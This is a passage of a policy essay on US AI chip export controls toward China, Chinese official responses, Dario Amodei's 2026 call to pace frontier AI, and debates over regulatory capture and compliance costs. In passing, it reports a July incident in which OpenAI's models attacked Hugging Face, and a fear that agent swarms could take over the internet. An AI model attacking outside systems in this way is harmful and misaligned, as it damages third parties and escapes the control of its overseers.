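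The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. The threshold for "significant" is a combined score of 12 million, and data centres that share work over a network count as one.

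That score equals about 760 H100s, which cost roughly $24 million at 2025 prices. At half utilisation, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month and match DeepSeek R1's training compute in about four months, but they would need more than eight years to reach 10²⁶. The rule therefore allows moderate training runs but stops large ones. However, it counts the computing power a data centre provides regardless of how the customer uses it, so a Chinese bank that rented 1,000 H100s to answer its customers' questions would fall under the rule just as a laboratory training a new model would.

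Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that middlemen might divert them to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, although the exporter must report the sale. Two data centres in the same Malaysian industrial park could therefore face different rules if only one has an American parent.

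### Security and commercial motives

In its 2022 announcement, the Bureau argued that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. An exporter cannot tell whether a chip it has shipped will train a chatbot or help design a missile, and the Chinese government encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces. A rule based on the buyer's stated purpose would therefore be easy to evade.

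The government offers less justification for the 2026 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres abroad to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) The document refers to threats to national security without describing one, and in the same sentence commits the United States to promoting worldwide adoption of American technology.

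Critics who see an economic aim often point to officials' talk of staying ahead. In September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. This alone is weak evidence, because a government can want a lead for military reasons. But the resulting controls hold back Chinese hospitals and carmakers as well as the army. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, for both civilian and military purposes.

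The revenue payments are harder to reconcile with the security case. Nvidia's 15% payment to the government does not change how much the H20 would strengthen China's army, and if the chip would not strengthen it, there was little security reason to stop its sale in April 2025. Yet the payments also count against the theory that Washington is steadily trying to contain Chinese industry, since a government with that aim would not have offered the much stronger H200. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave another motive in July 2025, telling CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China its fourth-best chip so that Chinese developers would become "addicted" to American technology.

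Trade bargaining explains some of the reversals better. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2025 that the H20 had served as a bargaining counter in talks with China, which was then restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need. As part of a trade truce that November, the two governments suspended some of their newest export controls for a year, including an American rule that extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries. In September 2026, they extended the truce by only two months. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) describes the short extension as pushing technology restrictions into the next round of talks, together with tariffs, rare earths and Chinese purchases of American goods.

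The November rule fits this pattern less well. It took effect the day Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named it among the threats to the détente. A government that saw the controls only as something to trade would probably not have tightened them that week, unless it wanted a new concession to offer later. But Bessent's Treasury had negotiated the truce, and according to the Bureau's announcement, it also wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

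On this record, the controls are a security measure with very wide economic effects, and since 2025 officials have been willing to sell exceptions to them. Whatever its purpose, the exemption for American-owned data centres also gives American companies a commercial advantage, because cloud customers in Malaysia or Brazil have a reason to choose an American provider. Washington can defend the exemption by arguing that it supervises American companies more easily than foreign ones.

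### What the controls have changed

China has much less computing power for AI than the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled public records of 500 large AI systems and estimated that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance in March 2025 and China had 15%. The records covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners of such systems publish little about them. The figures also don't show how much of the difference the export controls caused, because American companies were spending far more on AI anyway.

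Better evidence that the controls matter comes from the companies that face them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The suspected trade through Singapore supports his claim, since companies would have little reason to take legal risks to rent chips abroad if equally good ones were freely available at home.

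The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. This short gap does not prove that the controls failed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. Chinese developers can also learn from American models and published research. A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a developer can serve and how many experiments it can run, neither of which shows up in the test scores of its best model.

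Nvidia's accounts give the clearest measure of the American cost. The company reported that the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 prevented $2.5 billion of sales in that quarter, and it expected to lose another $8 billion in the next. The combined loss is about 12% of its $91 billion revenue over the two quarters. It also wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. These are the company's own estimates, and it was lobbying against the rule at the time. Its total revenue still grew because demand elsewhere was strong.

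In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. US export controls caused only part of that fall. After the US government again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China, Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it, which left more of the market to domestic suppliers.

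Those suppliers have grown quickly from a small base. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, reported revenue of 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million) for the first half of 2025, about 44 times its revenue a year earlier. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions, most of them considerably faster. Kessler had a reason to choose a low figure because he was defending his agency's policy, but a much higher one would still have left Huawei far behind.

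### Slowing China or building its industry

Critics of the controls argue that they speed up Chinese self-reliance. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions will only push the country's firms to build their own AI ecosystem. Huang has made a similar case in the United States, arguing that American companies should compete for Chinese developers before Huawei wins them.

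The controls shelter Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor. But the Chinese government was spending heavily on a domestic chip industry years before 2022, so some of the industry's growth would have happened anyway. The limits on chip sales give Chinese factories more customers, but those factories have a harder time expanding because equipment is also restricted.

Both sides could be right, at different times. Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would buy 100 units of computing power this year, and their purchases would grow 50% a year. With controls they can import only 20 units a year, and domestic factories supply 10 this year. If those factories double their output annually, China's yearly supply stays below what it would have been without controls until the ninth year, when it exceeds that level. If they triple it, this happens in the fifth year. From then on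 China gets more computing power each year than it would have without controls, and it has an industry that no foreign government can shut off.

The case for the controls therefore depends on when computing power matters most and on whether the equipment limits remain effective. Anthropic's Amodei expects the next three to five years to be decisive. If he is right, even a control that strengthened China's industry after eight years would be worthwhile. But if Chinese output tripled annually, the benefit could run out by the end of that three-to-five-year period.

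### Beijing's answer to the call for a slowdown

In an essay of September 12, 2026, Amodei asked AI companies to slow down and Washington to keep denying China advanced chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also called for action against smuggling and against remote access to data centres abroad, and that the Commerce Department restricted such access two months later. Amodei wrote that these measures would slow China enough "to widen America's lead significantly" if governments carried them out well.

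China's foreign ministry replied two days later. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). In the quoted words, Guo objected to confrontation but did not reject a slowdown as such. An editorial in the state-backed Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

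In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by accepting that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that Amodei also has a commercial motive, because cheap Chinese open-weight models compete with Anthropic's.

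Amodei's two requests are consistent. A country with a longer lead can slow down for longer before a rival catches up, and a rival that is falling behind may have more reason to negotiate. But a joint slowdown would preserve whatever gap existed when it began, so Amodei was in effect proposing to widen the gap and then freeze it. China would have little reason to trust that the Americans would use their extra time for safety, especially since Trump commented the day after the essay appeared that "whoever wins AI, wins".

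The essay also arrived in the middle of a dispute over distillation. On September 8, three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). China's commerce ministry answered the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue" and accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". It added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. (Stan presents a version of the hegemony remark as a reply to Amodei, but the ministry made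 it three days before his essay appeared.)

The ministry had made the same complaint of a double standard in July, when it accused Washington of "AI hegemony", according to China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026). It is right that distillation is common, but its comparison leaves out consent. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to use and adapt, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs.

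If a Chinese developer can use distillation to copy part of an American model's ability through ordinary access to it, the developer needs fewer chips to keep up. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cites an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. The more important distillation is, the less one can tell from the gap whether the chip controls work, and the more pressure Washington faces to restrict access to the models too.

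### The September summit

Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 24. According to the White House fact sheet in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), their governments established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, which is to meet again by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

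The summit's announced outcomes included no limit on training and no change to the chip controls. Most concerned trade. The two sides agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, China planned to buy American coal, and talks continued on American complaints about rare earth supplies. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the leaders left unresolved.

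Beijing soon linked the new dialogue to its complaints about market access. In October, after Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, the commerce ministry issued a statement accusing the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and urging it to make good use of the AI dialogue (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). In November, the foreign ministry called the remote-access rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

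At the Shenzhen meeting two days later, the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips and export controls remained in dispute. The two governments can discuss AI safety while one restricts the other's access to chips. They have not yet tried to agree on anything as demanding as a cap on training, which would require each to trust the other's reasons.

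### Access to chips in return for safety rules

Control of the chip supply could instead be used to press states to regulate frontier AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that failed to regulate frontier AI to an agreed standard. An international agency would help set the standard and check compliance.

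Belfield takes the idea from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which forbids members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not accept international safeguards. He thinks such a system would suit chips even better, because many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting states control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The essential chip suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips are also hard to stockpile because they become outdated within a few years, so a state cut off for breaking the rules would soon lack up-to-date chips.

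He would build the system in stages. Governments would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owner in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and its main customers. Audits of suppliers would follow, then security features on the chips, such as a way to verify their location. Members would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the last stage.

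| | Current US controls | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses access | Mainly China and companies with Chinese parents | Any state without approved safety regulation |
| How a state regains access | No stated route | It adopts the safeguards and passes inspection |
| Who decides | The US government | Member states, with advice from an international agency |
| What members must do at home | Nothing about the safety of their own AI | Regulate their own frontier developers |

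Two hypothetical cases show the difference. A Chinese laboratory that tests every model thoroughly and admits inspectors still needs a licence under the November rule to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, while an American company that tests nothing can use 100,000 at home. Under Belfield's agreement, the Chinese laboratory could qualify once its government joined, and the United States would have to regulate the American company to remain a member in good standing.

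Belfield's agreement would impose a fairly narrow obligation but a broad penalty. He estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the agreement would leave phones and laptops alone, unlike the ban on sales to non-members in MIRI's draft. But a state that lost access because it refused to regulate a few developers would lose chips for running models as well as for training them. Its hospitals and software companies would have to go without those chips, or rent computing power abroad if the agreement let them.

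Belfield recognises that the agreement could seem to divide states unfairly into those allowed to possess a dangerous technology and those forbidden to, a complaint critics also make about the nuclear treaty. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the conditions. He also expects that the inspection agency would probably start with American allies and without China. But he argues that the agreement would at least give China a path to better access, unlike controls that cut it off completely.

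That comparison was fair when Belfield wrote the paper in 2024. Since then, Washington has shown that access to chips can also depend on rare earths or a share of revenue. China might reasonably doubt that passing a safety inspection would be enough to get chips, or to keep getting them during the next trade dispute. Belfield also predicted that the controls would continue because both American parties supported them, but this has held only in part.

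The hardest condition for the United States would be giving up the goal of keeping its lead. If China adopted the safeguards and its laboratories passed inspection, members would have to let it buy the best chips, even if it then caught up. Neither the 2022 announcement nor the November 2026 release describes anything China could do to regain access. An explicit offer to restore access on those terms would be strong evidence that Washington wanted chip controls for safety.

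The offer would also be worth less each year. Belfield assumed that China was years or decades from making its own advanced chips in quantity. If the present controls shorten that time, they will use up the leverage a safety agreement would need, because a country that can make its own chips has little reason to accept inspectors in return for imports.

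## How firms contest safety rules as a competitive weapon

Companies, like governments, can use safety measures against competitors. A company may support a rule because it will hurt its rivals more, or oppose one because it profits from the activity the rule would restrict. Either way, it will talk about the public good. In the autumn of 2026, suspicion of such motives fell mostly on Anthropic, whose chief executive called for slower AI development two months before the company went public.

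### Why a company might want to be regulated

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs. If rivals' costs rise by more, the rivals sell less or charge more, and the company can then charge more too. It gains if

rise in the market price > rise in its own cost per unit sold.

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on testers, auditors and lawyers. The table shows this cost as a share of sales for three developers and compares it with two other rules.

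| Rule | Large developer ($10 billion of sales) | Medium developer ($600 million) | Small developer ($100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million a year for everyone | 0.2% | 3.3% | 20% |
| The same, but only above $500 million of sales | 0.2% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Monitoring that costs 2% of sales | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If the small developer made a 15% profit on sales before the rules, the first rule turns its $15 million profit into a $5 million loss, and it may have to close. If the large developer can then raise its prices by 1% without losing customers, it takes in another $100 million, five times what it pays to comply. The second rule protects the small developer but leaves the medium one, probably the more serious challenger, with the heaviest burden for its size.

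Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win political support. Baptists in the American South wanted a law against Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same law because it closed their legal competitors for the day. Without any need for the two groups to coordinate, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to support the law, and the bootleggers could quietly give them money.

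A law that stopped people from drinking would have pleased the Baptists but ruined the bootleggers, so the bootleggers cared a great deal about how the law worked. American coal policy shows how much the design of a rule can matter. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while mining interests in the east, where much of the coal is high in sulphur, wanted to stop power stations from switching to cleaner western coal. The danger from sulphur was real, but the scrubber rule was an expensive way to reduce it.

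### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

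He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
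3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other developers. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argued that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

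Competitors quickly supported the call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that developers need to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his reply in full. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. The head of Google DeepMind and the chief executive of Microsoft were also supportive, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

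### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei acknowledged that people had long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics had also made this accusation against the employees' July open letter on pacing, which he signed. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found some merit in the accusation, and in the complaint that the signatories were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

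Critics of the September essay pointed first to its timing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors commercially, had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares. He believes Amodei is sincere but "not worried enough to delay going public". He also thinks that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way.

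Others pointed to price competition. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American developers were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models eroded their commercial advantage. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs to keep the "effective oligopoly" it shares with a few other companies unless its revenue keeps accelerating. This argument has some force because Anthropic has made large commitments to buy cloud computing, and a price war could leave it unable to pay for them.

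David Sacks, who was the White House AI czar until March and still advises the president, objected to the second step. He told the companies to go ahead and slow down but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also rejected an approval system that would replace product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker.

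A joint slowdown might appeal to developers for financial reasons unrelated to safety. According to its accounts, Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing that did not serve customers. If all the leading developers agreed to cut such spending by a fifth, Anthropic would save about $1.3 billion every six months without falling behind any of them, although its long contracts would delay some of the saving. But customers would wait longer for better models, and competition law exists largely to prevent competitors from making such agreements.

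Sacks's alternative might break the law. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies to "agree not to build it", but Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law could prevent competitors from coordinating a pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of prosecution may discourage even joint testing and the sharing of safety information. A legal limit set by the government would avoid much of this difficulty, since the developers would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other.

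Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest dangers, because a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets. Liability works better for ordinary harms. From December 9, 2026, the European Union applies strict liability to standalone software, so a victim need not prove the maker was careless.

Investors and researchers had other explanations. The investor Michael Burry called the campaign "self-serving", according to Slashdot. He argued that warnings of danger create hype before share sales and that a slowdown could hide already weakening growth. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, recalled that in 2019 Amodei had considered the much weaker GPT-2 too dangerous to release openly. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, thinks talk of extinction lets companies avoid discussing present harms such as autonomous weapons.

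Some of these criticisms conflict with each other. If the proposed limits would slow AI, they would also lower the growth that investors expect, so proposing them would be a poor way to promote a share sale. The proposal could work as hype only if investors assume that the limits will never constrain AI development, and in that case the limits can't protect Anthropic from competitors either. Burry also argued that fast competition helps incumbents, which would give them a reason to oppose a slowdown.

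September was also not an obvious time for Anthropic to freeze the market. Anthropic led in revenue, but OpenAI had released Astra nine days earlier, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality. Any rule that kept companies' relative positions as they were that week would have preserved OpenAI's technical advantage.

### How the supporters answer

Supporters reply that the proposed rules exempt small developers. Anthropic's June framework, for example, would apply only above certain levels of AI revenue or research spending, which most start-ups don't reach.

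Sacks made a more specific complaint in October about the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. He wrote that its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. He exaggerated the number of companies, but a fixed threshold does cover more models every year. A test of revenue or spending, like the one in Anthropic's framework, would remove most of the problem.

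Supporters also say that the rules would most constrain the companies proposing them. That is true of caps and speed limits, because Anthropic has staked its future on better models, but paperwork would burden smaller companies more. A $20 million compliance bill would be 0.03% of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter rate, and 4% of sales for a company that sells $500 million a year.

Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators before any law required it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because evaluators with wide access could embarrass the company, though Karpf doubts they will. Anthropic can ask the evaluators it invites to leave, whereas bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because the government sends them. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's engineers earn, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs there, and if Anthropic's backers pay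 them a salary similar to the engineers', they will depend on the people they are checking. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. Anthropic's own history supports his worry about voluntary promises, since the company dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally in February 2026.

Many people who want limits have nothing to sell. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 in 2024. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry days before Amodei's essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Gulf News. His warning supports the case for limits without favoring Anthropic. The employees who signed the July letter are a less clear example, since AI developers often pay staff partly in shares.

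Several critics of Anthropic also want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for thinking that no rules are necessary, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply them. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that the public interest needs stronger protection than companies' own promises. These critics worry that regulatory capture will make the rules too weak.

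### Open-weight developers

Developers of open-weight models have particular reason to worry about safety rules, because a rule can exclude them without mentioning them. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor how they use it. A law that required every developer to be able to do both would be easy for Anthropic to obey and impossible for an open-weight competitor of any size.

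In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter defending open-weight AI, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans on open-weight models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). A company trying to shut out its cheapest competitors would have had good reason to support a ban.

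In *An open letter to Dario*, the software developer Jake Gold (2026) suggests a harder test of Amodei's sincerity. His proposal would require companies to publish the parameters of any model they offer to the public, but not of models they keep for internal use. Competitors could then run Anthropic's best model for little more than the price of the computing, so Anthropic would have much less money to train the next one, and less reason to.

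The proposal would certainly cost Anthropic a great deal, but it is a poor safety measure. Anyone could remove the safeguards from a published model and use it to write cyberattacks. A developer could also keep its strongest models to itself and use them to automate research, which is the danger Amodei mentions first. His refusal would therefore reveal little about his motives.

### Companies that profit from loose rules

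Opponents of limits have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November, told a conference in September that companies should "run as fast as you can" and wait to release a product until they know it is safe. Nvidia sells the chips these companies use. It also benefits from open models, because they keep a few large customers from dominating AI and designing their own chips (Lambert, 2026, *Open-source AI without Jensen*).

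Opponents of a slowdown also appeal to the national interest. President Trump, telephoning Huang on stage at another event that week, called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only benefit China, according to Slashdot. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear was "becoming a panic".

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut their models down, and submit to audits. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that rules with consequences for national security belonged in federal law. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate to create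 an agency to license powerful models.

Opponents often argued on behalf of start-ups, but the final bill covered only the most expensive models and modified versions on which a developer spent more than $10 million. Their argument about indirect effects was stronger. Many start-ups build on models that Meta gives away, and if Meta had stopped publishing them for fear of lawsuits, companies far outside the bill's scope would have lost the models they relied on. In vetoing the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom instead argued that its focus on the largest models could create a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

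The argument then moved into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules over a patchwork of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic could each accuse the other company of buying the rules it wanted, but Leading the Future had raised about six times as much as Anthropic gave.

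Some companies came to favor formal rules because they could no longer predict what the government would do. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the export order against Anthropic in June, executives whose industry had donated heavily to Trump's campaign told Politico that his improvised controls were worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Their desire for predictability is selfish, but it gives them no particular reason to want rules that hurt smaller competitors.

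### Evidence beyond motive

Research on other industries confirms that regulation can favour large companies, though less simply than the capture charge suggests. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang (2022) used records of workers' occupations to estimate that employers spend an average of 1.34% of their wage bill on staff who deal with regulation. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones, perhaps because many rules exempt the smallest. This resembles the second rule in the table above, under which the medium developer suffers most.

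The EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, is a closer comparison. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with tools such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

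GDPR had a larger effect on new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They estimate that the law caused about a third of them to disappear and halved the number of new apps.

Both results concern a law that applied to almost everyone who handled personal data, so they are stronger evidence against a broad AI law than against one that covers a dozen developers. The websites' behaviour is still relevant to a narrow law, because if a government certifies frontier models, cautious hospitals or banks may choose only certified suppliers, and even small developers that the law exempts could lose customers.

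For AI, the best available evidence is which provisions each company has supported.

| Company or leader | Position | Fit with commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Asked California to drop SB 1047's new agency and its penalties before any harm had occurred, then gave the amended bill cautious support | Good, since the changes made compliance easier |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Opposed blanket bans on open-weight models | Poor, since a ban would have removed cheap competitors |
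| Anthropic, 2026 | Asked Washington to keep denying advanced chips to China | Good, since the policy holds back rivals and costs Anthropic little |
| OpenAI, 2024 and 2026 | Opposed SB 1047, then promised to admit evaluators | Good at first, then mixed |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | Supported SB 1047 while building xAI | Mixed, since the bill would also have bound the companies he was chasing |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Opposed a slowdown and defended open models | Good, since both positions help it sell chips |

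Anthropic's record looks more like an effort to replace stricter state rules with ones it can accept than a campaign to raise domestic rivals' costs. A company trying to raise those costs would want a strict licence, slow approval and a strong agency. Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047, and its leaked 2026 bill would have required the government to go to court before blocking a model. The charge of protectionism is much stronger for the chip controls, which restrict foreign competitors but not Anthropic.

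### What a selfish motive proves

A company's profit from a rule is not evidence that the danger is imaginary. A firm that makes smoke alarms gains from a law requiring them, and houses still burn. But the profit does reduce how much anyone can learn from the company's support. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a proposed AI limit is necessary. A company that would profit from the limit might campaign for it with a probability of 90% if it is necessary and 60% if it is not. Its campaign should then raise the legislator's estimate only to

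0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

A researcher who would lose a well-paid job by warning that a limit on training is necessary might have a 50% chance of doing so if the limit is necessary and a 5% chance if it is not. The warning should then raise an estimate that the limit is necessary from 50% to 91%. The same reasoning applies to opponents of a limit. Nvidia would probably object to a slowdown whether or not the danger was real, so its objection is weak evidence that AI is safe.

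A company's selfish motive for backing a rule can help show where the rule may be badly designed, as the scrubber requirement was. Congress can judge the parts of Amodei's plan separately. It could require embedded evaluators but have a public body choose them and pay them from a levy on all large developers, which would meet most of Karpf's objections. It could set a speed limit itself rather than let the companies negotiate one in private. Chip controls need their own justification, because a company's willingness to accept inspectors in its offices is not evidence that its foreign competitors should have fewer chips.

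## Telling a safety measure from disguised protection

Governments' motives are as hard to judge as companies', and two disputes about AI rules concern them. American officials and companies complain that the EU's AI Act burdens American developers. States without frontier developers have reason to fear that a worldwide compute cap would keep them behind permanently. Defenders of both measures answer that the rules treat everyone alike.

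### The AI Act and American developers

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. In July Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which developers can use to comply with the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations, he claimed, were designed to harm American technology, although his main targets were rules for online platforms.

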